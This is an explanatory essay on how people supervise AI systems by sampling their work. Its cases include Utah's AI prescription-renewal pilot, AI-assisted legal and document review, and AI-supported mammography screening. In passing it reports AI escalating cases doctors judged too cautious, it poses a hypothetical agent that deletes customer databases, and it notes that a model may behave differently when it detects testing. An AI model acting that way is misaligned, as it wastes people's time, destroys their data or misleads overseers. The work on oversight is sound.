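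In May, Utah published results for the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the recommendations. The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors thought this was right in 69% of them and too cautious in 31%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

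Out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend about 720 renewals and escalate the other 280, 87 of them unnecessarily. The first doctor would question 65 of the recommended renewals, and about 22 of those would still lack approval after the second review.

The 97% agreement rate is the weaker evidence. Second doctors reviewed only the disagreements, so their answers could raise the rate but not lower it. Reviewing the approved cases too might have revealed some that the first doctor should have questioned. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on the information that the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a symptom, they might never have known. Utah has since begun an independent review.

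But doctors do not always agree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed among themselves. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, after about three months the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreement cases as minor-to-moderate at most. Since a doctor had to authorise every prescription in that period, the lack of incidents is weak evidence that the system would be safe without that check.

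The agreement lists the measures that matter in each phase, including how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass mark. Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, whose system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, does set one. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the system in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short, and its 97% would also fail, although the two companies may not count agreement in the same way.

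### The medical board's objection

Eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April, asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. They said they had learned of it only after it went live. They also argued that a refill is a clinical decision that requires checking for side effects and new drug interactions and deciding whether the drug still works. Without that assessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for years.

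The state refused a day later. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a licensed doctor reviews every refill in phase one, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. It said medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, the system must show consistent safety before phase two begins, and the state could change or cancel the pilot. It also invited the board to review the data.

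This answers the worry about patients in phase one, but phase one is meant to justify the later phases, when patients will get their drugs before any doctor reviews the prescription. The American College of Physicians has urged the board to oppose that step until independently validated evidence shows it is safe.

The state makes a better argument in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which compares the system with ordinary practice. Busy clinics often process refills from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. The memo also concedes that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not recent blood tests or a doctor's reasons for stopping a drug. These gaps matter most in the long-term conditions that the pilot covers.

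The memo therefore proposed different levels of review for different drugs. Flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and similar drugs would come off the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any warning sign would send the case to a doctor. These patients would also have to see a doctor at around day 90. This is close to how a hospital would treat a resident. The system may be ready to renew a cholesterol drug with little supervision but not a blood thinner.

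In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Seven months in, the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare. By October, the state's programme also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Doctronic's agreement ran for twelve months from October 2025 and could be extended once, by up to a year.

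Utah's plan is weaker than the factory rules on when to tighten review again. The state can cancel the pilot or demand changes, but the plan doesn't specify which results would move the system from sampling back to full review. A rule agreed in advance would be easier to enforce than a judgement made later, when thousands of patients may depend on the service.

### A law firm built around AI

Garfield.Law, which the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised in 2025, uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court in England and Wales. It drafts reminders, formal demands and court documents. Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded it, planned to check every output at first and a sample later.

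The SRA's approval limits what the system can do. It cannot propose case law, where invented citations are a known danger, and it needs the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything it produces. Small debt claims are also fairly uniform, so success with a hundred of them is reasonable evidence that the system will handle the next one well.

The SRA did not say in its announcement what record would justify the move to sampling. Young's plan resembles a formal entrustment decision, but one person with a financial interest in the outcome would make it. Doctronic is in a similar position because its own doctors do the reviewing. Members of a hospital committee may also want more residents working alone, but they usually have no ownership stake in the hospital.

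### How users relax their own checks

Most people who delegate work to AI agents have no regulator to agree phases with, so they decide for themselves when to stop checking. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, who had fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%.

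Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, which would be a move from direct to indirect supervision. Part of the rise may occur just because these users no longer approve each action, since someone who does can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt.

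The figures show that people relax their checks, but not whether they are right to do so. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind. Automatic approval also covers many kinds of action, so a user who has seen the agent fix a hundred small bugs may give it the same freedom to change a database.

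Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. It could see some form of human involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Complex tasks take more steps, so approving every step is more tedious. Even so, a hospital would review complex work more closely than simple work.

### A new model with the old name

A resident is still the same doctor after a holiday, but a company can replace the model behind an AI product overnight and keep the product's name. Part of the product's track record then comes from a model that no longer does the work.

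In an early example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, on whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. Critics replied that the newer version had mostly changed its default guess rather than lost an ability. But either way, a user who relied on the answers would have been misled, and the product's name did not indicate the change. Both versions are long obsolete, but the problem applies to any product whose model changes.

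Doctronic's system is likely to change too. In its proposal, the company promises to update the system regularly and to use clinical outcomes in training, but the proposal does not require the system to return to an earlier phase after an update. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found many escalations too cautious. That might well be an improvement, but the five-month figures would then describe a more cautious system than the one treating patients. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, has warned that once people accept an AI tool, its vendor may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it first received, as TechTarget reported.

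Most updates leave most of a system's behaviour unchanged, so discarding the whole record after each one would be excessive. US medical device regulation takes a more practical approach. Under guidance the Food and Drug Administration completed in 2024, the maker of an AI-enabled device can submit a plan for future changes along with the device. In the plan, the maker describes what it expects to change, how it will test each change, and what results would be acceptable. Changes within the plan need no new application.

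A supervisor without a regulator could do something similar by staying on one version, testing each new version on old cases, and reviewing its work more closely for a while. This would treat an update as irregular production, which is enough to end reduced inspection under ISO 2859-1 even if no batch has failed.

### Uneven competence

Supervisors decide task by task what to entrust to a resident, but they also generalise a little from one task to another. A resident who places central lines well has steady hands, can read an ultrasound screen and keeps the equipment sterile, so she will probably learn other needle procedures quickly. If she can manage a complicated infection, her supervisor doesn't need to check that she can read a drug label.

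The same inference is less safe with an AI system. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when answers had to be consistent across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Most of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The test was built from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general. But it shows that strong models still fail at things a supervisor wouldn't think to check in a person.

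To decide how to respond to a system's errors, a supervisor needs to know how they are distributed as well as the average error rate. Suppose two systems each get 97% of cases right. One always fails on the same 3% of cases, perhaps those with handwritten notes, while the other has a 3% chance of failing on any case. If both systems see every case ten times, the first gets 97% of the cases right all ten times and the second only about 74%. A supervisor can deal with the first system's errors by sending handwritten notes to a person. The second system's errors can occur in any case, although running it several times and comparing the answers may expose some of them.

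Supervisors should therefore entrust AI systems with narrower tasks than they would give people, at least until someone has tested how far success carries over from one task to another. It may be sensible to treat "renewing prescriptions" as a single task for a trainee doctor, but Utah has had to consider individual drugs for Doctronic's system.

Supervisors also can't assume that skill comes with the other qualities they look for. The escalations in Doctronic's pilot do measure one of those qualities, which is how well the system recognises cases it should not decide. The system erred on the side of caution in 31% of escalations, which takes up some of doctors' time. The more dangerous errors are among the cases it did not escalate, and from phase two onwards patients would already have the drugs by the time a doctor found those errors.

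### Testing on thousands of cases

AI systems are much easier to test than trainees. A hospital can test a model on thousands of cases before it treats anyone, while a resident may place only a few dozen central lines in all her training. The tests can include emergencies that a resident might not see in ten years, and they can repeat a case with small changes to reveal inconsistency. Testing also addresses much of the worry about updates. A new version may void the old record, but the hospital can rerun every test overnight and build a new record in far less time than it takes to train another doctor.

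The reply is strongest where someone knows the right answers and the test cases resemble the real work. Otherwise, even a large number of cases can make a system look more reliable than it is. Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. In the pilot, doctors agreed with 91% of the prescription renewals it recommended. The pilot does not contradict the study, because the tasks and measures were different, but a reader who took 99.2% as a forecast for renewals would have been too optimistic. Test results can also mislead if a model saw the cases in training, or if it detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

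A resident passes exams and then works under supervision, because the exams cannot reproduce a real ward. The same order makes sense for AI. The system is first tested on thousands of cases to find the tasks it does badly, and then people check its real work for a period. The rarer the errors the supervisor needs to rule out, the longer that period should be. Checking the work on 250 patients would almost certainly reveal a mistake that affects one patient in ten, but would probably miss one that affects one in a thousand.

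## How many items to check

A doctor who checks 250 randomly chosen patients has a 78% chance of missing a mistake that affects one patient in a thousand, because 0.999 multiplied by itself 250 times is about 0.78. The doctor can use the same arithmetic to work out how many patients to check for a given chance of finding the mistake.

### When the sample contains no errors

Suppose 5% of a law firm's letters contain an error and a partner picks letters at random. The chance that the first two are both error-free is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and the chance that n letters are all error-free is 0.95 to the power n. For 59 letters, this is 4.8%. A partner who reads 59 letters and finds no errors can therefore rule out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, because at such a rate fewer than 5% of samples that size would be error-free.

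For any error rate p, the partner needs the smallest n that makes (1 − p)ⁿ no greater than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Error rate to rule out | Letters to check, if none has an error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

When p is small, n is roughly 3 ÷ p. Doctors use this rule in reverse. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. After n operations without one, the risk could still be as high as 3 ÷ n, so a hundred operations without a death rule out only death rates above 3%. In Utah's prescription pilot, a perfect record on the first 250 patients would have ruled out only error rates above about 1.2%.

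A partner who had strong reasons to expect careless work should still have doubts after a clean sample, because 95% confidence does not mean a 95% chance that the letters are good enough. The figure also applies only to a sample the partner planned in advance. If 5% of the letters are bad and the firm draws a new sample of 59 whenever it finds an error, it has an even chance of getting a clean sample within 14 tries. This is tempting with an AI system, which can rewrite all the letters in minutes.

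### Tolerable error and two ways to be wrong

Before auditors draw a sample, they decide how much error they can accept. Under AS 2315, the audit sampling standard, they set a tolerable rate, such as the share of payments that may lack a manager's approval, when they test a company's controls. When they test the amounts in an account, they set a tolerable misstatement, which is the largest error the account could contain without making the company's financial statements materially wrong.

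The PCAOB gives an example with a tolerable deviation rate of 5%. If an auditor examines 60 items and finds no deviations, the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% is acceptably low. If the auditor finds two or more, that risk may be too high. Two in 60 is only 3.3%, but a population with a true rate of 5% would produce two or fewer deviations in 42% of such samples.

An auditor who checks only a sample can accept a misstated account or reject a correct one. The PCAOB treats wrongful rejection mainly as an efficiency problem, since the auditor will usually do more tests and discover that the account is correct. Wrongful acceptance is more serious because the auditor has no reason to keep looking.

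If reviewers check only the smallest sample that protects against bad work, they will often reject good work too. Each plan in the table has at most a 5% chance of accepting work in which 5% of items are bad.

| Items checked | Errors allowed | Chance of rejecting work with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 45% |
| 93 | 1 | 24% |
| 124 | 2 | 13% |

An auditor who expects a few errors should therefore plan a larger sample to allow for them. The agreement between Utah and Legion Health has a related weakness. A system that barely passed the first stage, with four disagreements in 250 requests, could have a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%.

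Evidence from other checks can reduce the sample needed. In the earlier audit risk example, other checks left so few misstatements that the tests of individual items could acceptably miss a third of them. Replacing 0.05 with one third in the formula cuts the sample for a 5% error rate from 59 to 22.

### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

A random sample of invoices gives a $400 invoice the same chance of selection as a $400,000 one, although an error in the larger invoice could matter far more. Auditors can give larger invoices a higher chance of selection by using monetary-unit sampling, in which they sample individual dollars instead of invoices. The Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), a guide to auditing US federal agencies, includes example documentation for the method.

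Suppose a company's books show that customers owe it $10 million. The tolerable misstatement is $500,000, and the auditor expects no errors. Since $500,000 is 5% of the balance, the auditor needs to check about 60 individual dollars and find nothing wrong, by the same formula as before. The auditor lists all the invoices in a row and divides $500,000 by 3 to get an interval of about $167,000. The auditor then picks a random dollar in the first interval and one dollar every $167,000 after that, and examines the invoice that each dollar belongs to.

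This makes 60 selections. An invoice for $16,700 has a one in ten chance of being selected, and any invoice larger than the interval is certain to be. An invoice for $400,000 contains at least two of the selected dollars, so the auditor may examine fewer than 60 invoices. Under a similar rule in AS 2315 for audit sampling in general, auditors should examine every item for which they cannot justify accepting any sampling risk, such as one whose potential misstatement could exceed the tolerable misstatement on its own.

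Suppose one selected invoice shows $10,000 when the customer owes $7,500. The error is 25% of the invoice amount, so the auditor applies 25% to the whole interval the invoice represents and gets a likely misstatement of about $42,000. The upper limit at 95% confidence rises from $500,000 to about $573,000, which is more than the auditor can tolerate. If the auditor had expected an error like this, they could have used a shorter interval to leave room for it.

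Monetary-unit sampling is poor at finding amounts that are too low. An invoice recorded at $1,000 instead of $100,000 has little chance of being selected, and one missing from the books has none. The PCAOB advises auditors to sample from a source that would include the missing items, such as shipping documents when looking for unrecorded sales. Reviewers of AI systems need to do the same. If a system flags suspicious payments, reviewers can sample its flags to estimate how many are false alarms, but they need to sample from all payments to find what it missed.

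### Reviewers who miss errors

These sample sizes assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. An auditor may examine a misstated item and not notice the misstatement. The PCAOB counts this as part of "nonsampling risk", which would remain even if the auditor examined every item.

If the reviewer catches only half the errors, an error rate of 1% produces findings in only 0.5% of items. The formula becomes

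n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p × c),

where c is the catch rate. Ruling out a 1% error rate then takes 598 items instead of 299. With a catch rate of 10%, it takes 2,995.

Doubling the sample makes up for a reviewer who misses half of all errors only if every error has the same chance of being caught. A reviewer who notices every wrong date and no invented citations may also catch half of all errors, but a clean sample of any size would provide no evidence about the citations.

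Another option is to have a second AI system judge all the work and have people measure how often that judge is wrong. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If it accepts 82% of all answers, the share that is correct is (0.82 − 0.30) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30), or 80%. But people still have to check enough answers to estimate the 95% and 30% rates, and any errors in those estimates will affect the result.

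*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using an AI judge saves human effort. Eight models judged one another's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers, making 56 pairings. The AI judge would have reduced the number of human checks in only six pairings, even under idealised conditions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human checks as simple random sampling. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge could score well by accepting nearly every answer and still be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

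Direct checking did quite well in the same study. With only 200 human-checked answers, the estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was typically off by about 2.5 percentage points. Choi and colleagues grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and sampled randomly from each group in proportion to its size. Because the sampling within each group was random, the estimate was unbiased even if the stated confidence was inaccurate.

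### Errors that come in batches

The formula also assumes that errors in different letters are independent. Suppose an AI system writes 300 letters in 30 batches of ten, with one template for each batch. If a template is wrong, most of the letters based on it may be wrong too, so the reviewer learns less from the second letter in a batch than from the first.

Statisticians measure this with a correlation. At 0, the letters in a batch are independent, and at 1, they are either all right or all wrong. For batches of m letters with a correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent letters is

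number of letters ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r).

With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 letters provide as much information as 300 ÷ 5.5, or about 55, independent letters. A clean result rules out only error rates above about 5%, whereas 300 independent letters would have ruled out rates above 1%.

The 5.5 comes from the variance of the number of errors in a batch. If the ten letters were independent, this would be ten times the variance for one letter. The correlation of 0.5 adds half of one letter's variance for each of the 90 ordered pairs of different letters, so the total is 55 times one letter's variance, or 5.5 times what it would be with independent letters. The conversion to a clean sample is approximate, but it gives the right answer when the correlation is 1, where the 300 letters count as 30, one for each batch.

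Reading more letters from the same batches hardly helps. If the batches were much larger and the reviewer read 100 letters from each of the 30, those 3,000 letters would give only as much information as about 59 independent ones. A reviewer who has time for 300 letters should spread them over as many batches as possible.

For an AI system, a batch might be everything it wrote from one set of instructions or during one session. The same problem affects Bodkin and colleagues' proposal for random "comprehension audits", in which AI researchers explain, without help from AI, work they are responsible for. They calculate that if people do not understand 25% of the work, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one piece that they do not understand. If people do not understand 5% of the work, it takes 90 audits. These figures assume that failures to understand are independent. If some teams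 read their AI agents' code and others don't, 17 audits of three teams are much less informative than 17 audits of 17 teams.

### Does more output need more checking?

The number of items a reviewer must check to rule out a given error rate depends little on the volume of work. To rule out a 1% error rate, a reviewer needs to check 258 letters out of 1,000, 294 out of 10,000, or 299 out of a million. According to the PCAOB's guidance, population size has "virtually no effect" on sample size unless the population is very small. So if a company's AI system starts producing a hundred times as much work, the same staff can still estimate the system's error rate.

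But the harm depends on the number of errors as well as the rate. An error rate of 1% means 10 bad letters in a batch of 1,000 and 10,000 in a batch of a million. To rule out ten or more bad letters in total, the firm has to check about 26% of the batch in either case, which is 258 letters out of 1,000 but about 259,000 out of a million.

In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) found the same problem within a single document. They built documents from claims in fact-checking datasets, put two false claims in each bad document, and simulated a reviewer who checks five claims at random and judges each one correctly. A bad document with ten claims passed 22% of the time, while one with 80 claims passed 88%.

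Long documents therefore pass more often, but passing is weaker evidence that they are sound. If half of all documents are sound, passing raises the chance that a ten-claim document is sound to 82%, but only to 53% for one with 80 claims. To reach 80%, the reviewer would have to check five of the ten claims, or 40 of the 80. The chance fell much less with length when the number of false claims also grew with length. The danger is greatest in long AI-written reports that are almost entirely right, because each added true statement makes the few false ones harder to find.

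### Errors too rare to sample

Random sampling is close to useless when one bad output would be a disaster. If exactly one of N items is bad, a random sample of n items has an n ÷ N chance of including it, so a 95% chance of finding it requires checking 95% of the items.

Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's database once in every 100,000 tasks. Ruling out that rate would take almost 300,000 checks with no errors. If the agent does a million tasks a year, it will delete about ten databases, and a reviewer who checks 1,000 random tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing any of those deletions. Sampling works for errors a firm can tolerate while it measures them. For other errors, the firm needs prior approval or limits on what the agent can do.

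Developers can also try to estimate the risk before a disaster happens. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful response, which gives some information even if no harmful response appears in the test. It found that the highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, and used this to forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as it had tested.

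These forecasts depend on the test resembling real use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that they can be wrong if the system later receives a rare kind of input that was absent from the test. It also proposes training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast, but no forecaster can predict failures on rare inputs if common inputs carry little information about them.

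### When the inputs keep changing

Results from a random sample apply only to the work the reviewer drew it from. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) shows how to use a random sample to decide which AI labels to accept in a fixed collection. The AI model outputs a label and an uncertainty score for every item. Experts check a random sample to estimate how many errors would get through at each level of uncertainty. They then label every item above an uncertainty cut-off chosen to keep the total error under 5% with 95% confidence.

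The method met its target on three collections of texts labelled by GPT-4o, now an old model, but saved only 14–28% of the experts' work. A simpler rule, which accepted every label with a stated uncertainty below 10%, would have saved 63% of the work on headlines about global warming, but would have left wrong labels on about 10% of the headlines.

A cut-off that works today may fail when the inputs change. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026) studies this problem in pathology, where experts identify cell types in tissue images. The mix of cells and their appearance vary across a slide, so the AI model's error rate varies too.

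Their method processes cells in batches of about 500 and sends a random 10% of each batch to an expert. For every cell, it lists the types that the AI model scores as plausible enough. If the list has at most one type, the cell can skip review and take the model's top choice as its label. Otherwise, an expert can choose from the list later.

The method uses the random checks to set how plausible a type must be to get onto a cell's list. If a check finds that the true type is missing from the list, the method lowers the threshold for that type, so later lists get longer and more cells are reviewed. If the true type is on the list, the method raises the threshold slightly. With a target error rate of 10%, each miss lowers the threshold nine times as much as each success raises it, so over time about one list in ten leaves out the true type.

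Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 315,404 cells from a pancreas, a lung and an ovary, using labels based on gene activity in place of experts' answers. The overall rate of wrong automatic labels stayed below 10%, and about 70% of cells in the lung images were labelled without review. Almost all of the pancreas's hormone-producing cells were sent for review, because the AI model was bad at recognising them. These made up only 2% of the pancreas cells, so a method that limited only the overall error rate could have mislabelled most of them and still met its target.

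The researchers also tried setting the threshold only once, using ten random batches from the pancreas. Over 200 repetitions, the final error rates varied widely around the 10% target, while continuous random checks kept them close to it. In a smaller test, with 1,374 cells that a trained annotator had labelled during real work, about 137 random checks were enough to keep the error near 10%.

The guarantee holds even if the inputs change or the AI model is poor, which makes it unusually useful for AI oversight. It requires random checks and correct expert judgments. The method also adjusts slowly for rare types, since a batch may contain few or none.

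A 10% limit on errors among all the unchecked cells is also weaker than it may seem. If 10 of every 100 cells get a random check and another 70 are labeled automatically without review, the limit allows nine errors among the 90 unchecked cells. All nine could be among the 70 automatic labels, so about 13% of those would be wrong. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so the system could label cells almost perfectly for weeks and then mislabel most of the cells on one patient's slide.

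## Which items to check

A law firm partner who can't read every letter her staff write can let them bring her the ones that worry them, pick the ones that look risky to her, or choose some at random.

Suppose the firm writes 1,000 letters and 40 contain a serious error. The paralegals ask for help with 60 letters, 12 of which would have gone out with such an error. The partner reads another 100 because they involve large sums or odd facts, and 16 of those contain one. She then draws 60 at random from the other 840, which include the last 12 letters with errors. For the table, suppose also that she recognises every error she sees.

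| How the letter reached her | Letters read | Errors found | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paralegal asked | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| It looked risky | 100 | 16 | 16% |
| Chance | 60 | 0.9 on average | 1.4% |

The random sample finds the fewest errors by far and has a 41% chance of finding none. But escalation only finds problems the paralegals have noticed and are willing to admit, and targeting only finds the kinds of problem the partner expects. If an outdated template had caused errors in 200 of those 840 letters, the paralegals would have asked the same questions and the partner would have picked the same risky letters, but her random sample would have contained about 14 of the 200.

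### Questions that nobody asked

The SRA's fictional conveyancing firm relied on escalation alone, and its outdated lease template went unnoticed for more than five years. The six paralegals didn't know they had to read the leases, so a change in the lease didn't prompt any questions. The partner had never taught them to use the template properly, and she did not investigate when the first clients complained. In the scenario, a disciplinary tribunal fines the firm £15,000.

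The partner could have found the mistake by comparing one recent letter, chosen at random, with the lease. Reading the letter alone would not have been enough, because it would have looked like all the others. When errors share a cause, a sample is a poor guide to the overall error rate, but finding one error can expose hundreds of bad letters.

Another of the SRA's fictional firms had 12 paralegals sending out consumer claims. Some took account of what defendants told them or asked the supervisor for advice, while others followed the process map and ignored defendants' replies. The supervisor worked three days a week, came from criminal litigation, and discussed cases only when someone asked him a question. So he heard from the more careful paralegals but not from those who most needed supervision.

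The firm hired three more lawyers and retrained the paralegals on when to escalate. It also told supervisors to pick live files at random from each paralegal every month. If they drew from all the files together, a careless paralegal with few cases could go unchecked for a long time.

### Estimating what a search missed

In American civil cases, each side must give the other the documents it has asked for, which lawyers call "responsive", if they are relevant and not privileged. A large company may have millions of documents to search, so its lawyers often use a form of targeted selection called technology-assisted review. In a common version, lawyers label some documents, software learns from the labels and ranks the rest by how likely they are to be responsive, and the lawyers read only those near the top. To estimate how many responsive documents they missed, the lawyers then read a random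 sample of the documents ranked too low to be read.

*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with 500,000 documents. An initial random sample suggests that 2% of them, or 10,000, are responsive. The review classifies 8,500 as responsive and discards the other 491,500. Lawyers then read 1,500 random documents from the discarded set and find ten responsive ones.

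- Ten out of 1,500 is 0.67%.
- Applied to 491,500 documents, that rate gives about 3,300 missed documents.
- If there are 10,000 responsive documents in all, the review found about 6,700 of them, or 67%.

Lawyers call this last figure "recall". The review missed a third of the responsive documents, even though the error rate in the discarded set was only 0.67%, because that set is so large. The low error rate could be misread as meaning that the review found more than 99% of the responsive documents.

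The estimate is also imprecise. With only ten responsive documents in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 41% to 83%. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the total of 10,000 responsive documents as exact. If that figure came from finding 30 responsive documents in a sample of 1,500, the true total could be anywhere from about 6,800 to 14,200.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), required a random sample from each of three groups: 500 documents that the review had marked responsive, 500 that a person had read and rejected, and 2,000 that the software had excluded and nobody had read. Multiplying each group's size by the share of responsive documents in its sample estimates the number of responsive documents found, the number that people wrongly rejected, and the number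 that the software left out. Recall is the number found divided by the sum of all three, so calculating it doesn't require a separate estimate of the total.

A lawyer familiar with the case reads all 3,000 documents without being told which group each came from or how it was classified. Knowing that the software had rejected a document might make the lawyer too ready to agree. When people have done the whole review by hand, the order requires the same kind of test, with 2,500 documents from the rejected set.

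According to the order, recall of about 70–80% is consistent with an adequate review but does not prove it. The parties must also consider what the missed documents contain. Missing forty copies of an email that the other side already has does little harm, but missing the only memo about a price agreement could decide the case. A random sample will probably not include that memo, so a good recall figure cannot show that the review found it.

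Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the review-software company Relativity, also describe a weakness of software that keeps learning during the review. The software shows lawyers the highest-ranked documents and learns from their decisions. If it gives a low rank to documents in which traders use a code word, the lawyers may never see one, and the software never learns that the word matters. Well-designed tools therefore add some random documents to the queue. Random selection can improve later targeting as well as measure what earlier targeting missed.

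### Rechecking normal smears

Laboratories examine cervical smears, which are samples of cells from the neck of the womb, for cancer and the changes that precede it. In US laboratories, a specialist called a cytotechnologist usually reads each slide first and passes any that look abnormal to a pathologist, a doctor who specialises in examining cells and tissue. A slide that the cytotechnologist wrongly calls normal would not reach the pathologist this way.

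Federal rules (42 CFR 493.1274) require laboratories to review at least 10% of the cases that their cytotechnologists call negative. The laboratory must choose cases at random from the whole caseload, but the selection must also include patients with a higher than average chance of developing cervical cancer. The New York State Department of Health (2016) pointed out that it need not include all such patients. The laboratory must complete the second reading before it reports those patients' results, and the cytotechnologist should not know in advance which slides it will choose. Laboratories where pathologists do all the screening are exempt from the 10% rule but need some other programme for finding errors.

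Combining the two methods can find more missed cases while still giving a reliable estimate of the error rate. Suppose a laboratory has 50,000 negative slides, 5,000 of them from high-risk patients. It has missed an abnormality in 2% of the high-risk slides and 0.4% of the others, or 280 slides in total, and its second readers catch every error in the slides they recheck. If it rechecks 5,000 slides drawn at random from all 50,000, it will find about 28 of the 280. If it draws 2,500 at random from each group instead, it will find about 60.

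The 60 errors are 1.2% of the slides rechecked, about double the true error rate, because high-risk slides make up a much larger share of the sample than of the caseload. The laboratory can correct for this by multiplying each group's error rate by the number of slides in that group, which gives 280 errors across the caseload (2% of 5,000 plus 0.4% of 45,000). This works because the laboratory chose slides at random within each group. If a supervisor had picked the worst-looking ones, the laboratory could not correct the figure.

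Even the better plan leaves 220 women with a wrong result. The 10% rule is therefore more useful for detecting poor screening than for protecting each patient. *Laboratory Requirements*, an older copy of the federal rules, also requires laboratories to count the negatives they reclassify after a second look and to compare each person's results with the whole laboratory's. When a patient turns out to have cancer or a high-grade abnormality, the laboratory must look again at her negative slides from the previous five years. This targeted selection, based on an outcome, can find mistakes that nobody could have picked out when the slides were new.

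### One radiologist or two

Breast screening programmes in Europe normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether an AI system could decide which mammograms needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

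The AI system, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to reveal only after reading the images. If the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the examination, so a fault in the AI system led to more review.

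| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, but a screening programme also needs to know about the cancers it missed. The last row of the table comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026). An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Counting these cancers helps show what screening missed, much as sampling the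 discarded documents does in a lawsuit, but the programme has to wait two years for the count.

The trial tested whether AI support raised the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The ratio of the rate with AI support to the rate with double reading was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial ruled out an increase that large. It did not establish a reduction, because the interval includes 1. When interval cancers are counted as misses, AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers and double reading found 73.8%, a statistically significant difference.

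This is unusually good evidence for targeted review, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the targeting. The AI system also marked suspicious areas, which may be why the radiologists found more cancers. The score probably accounted for most of the reduction in work, since only 7% of examinations received a 10.

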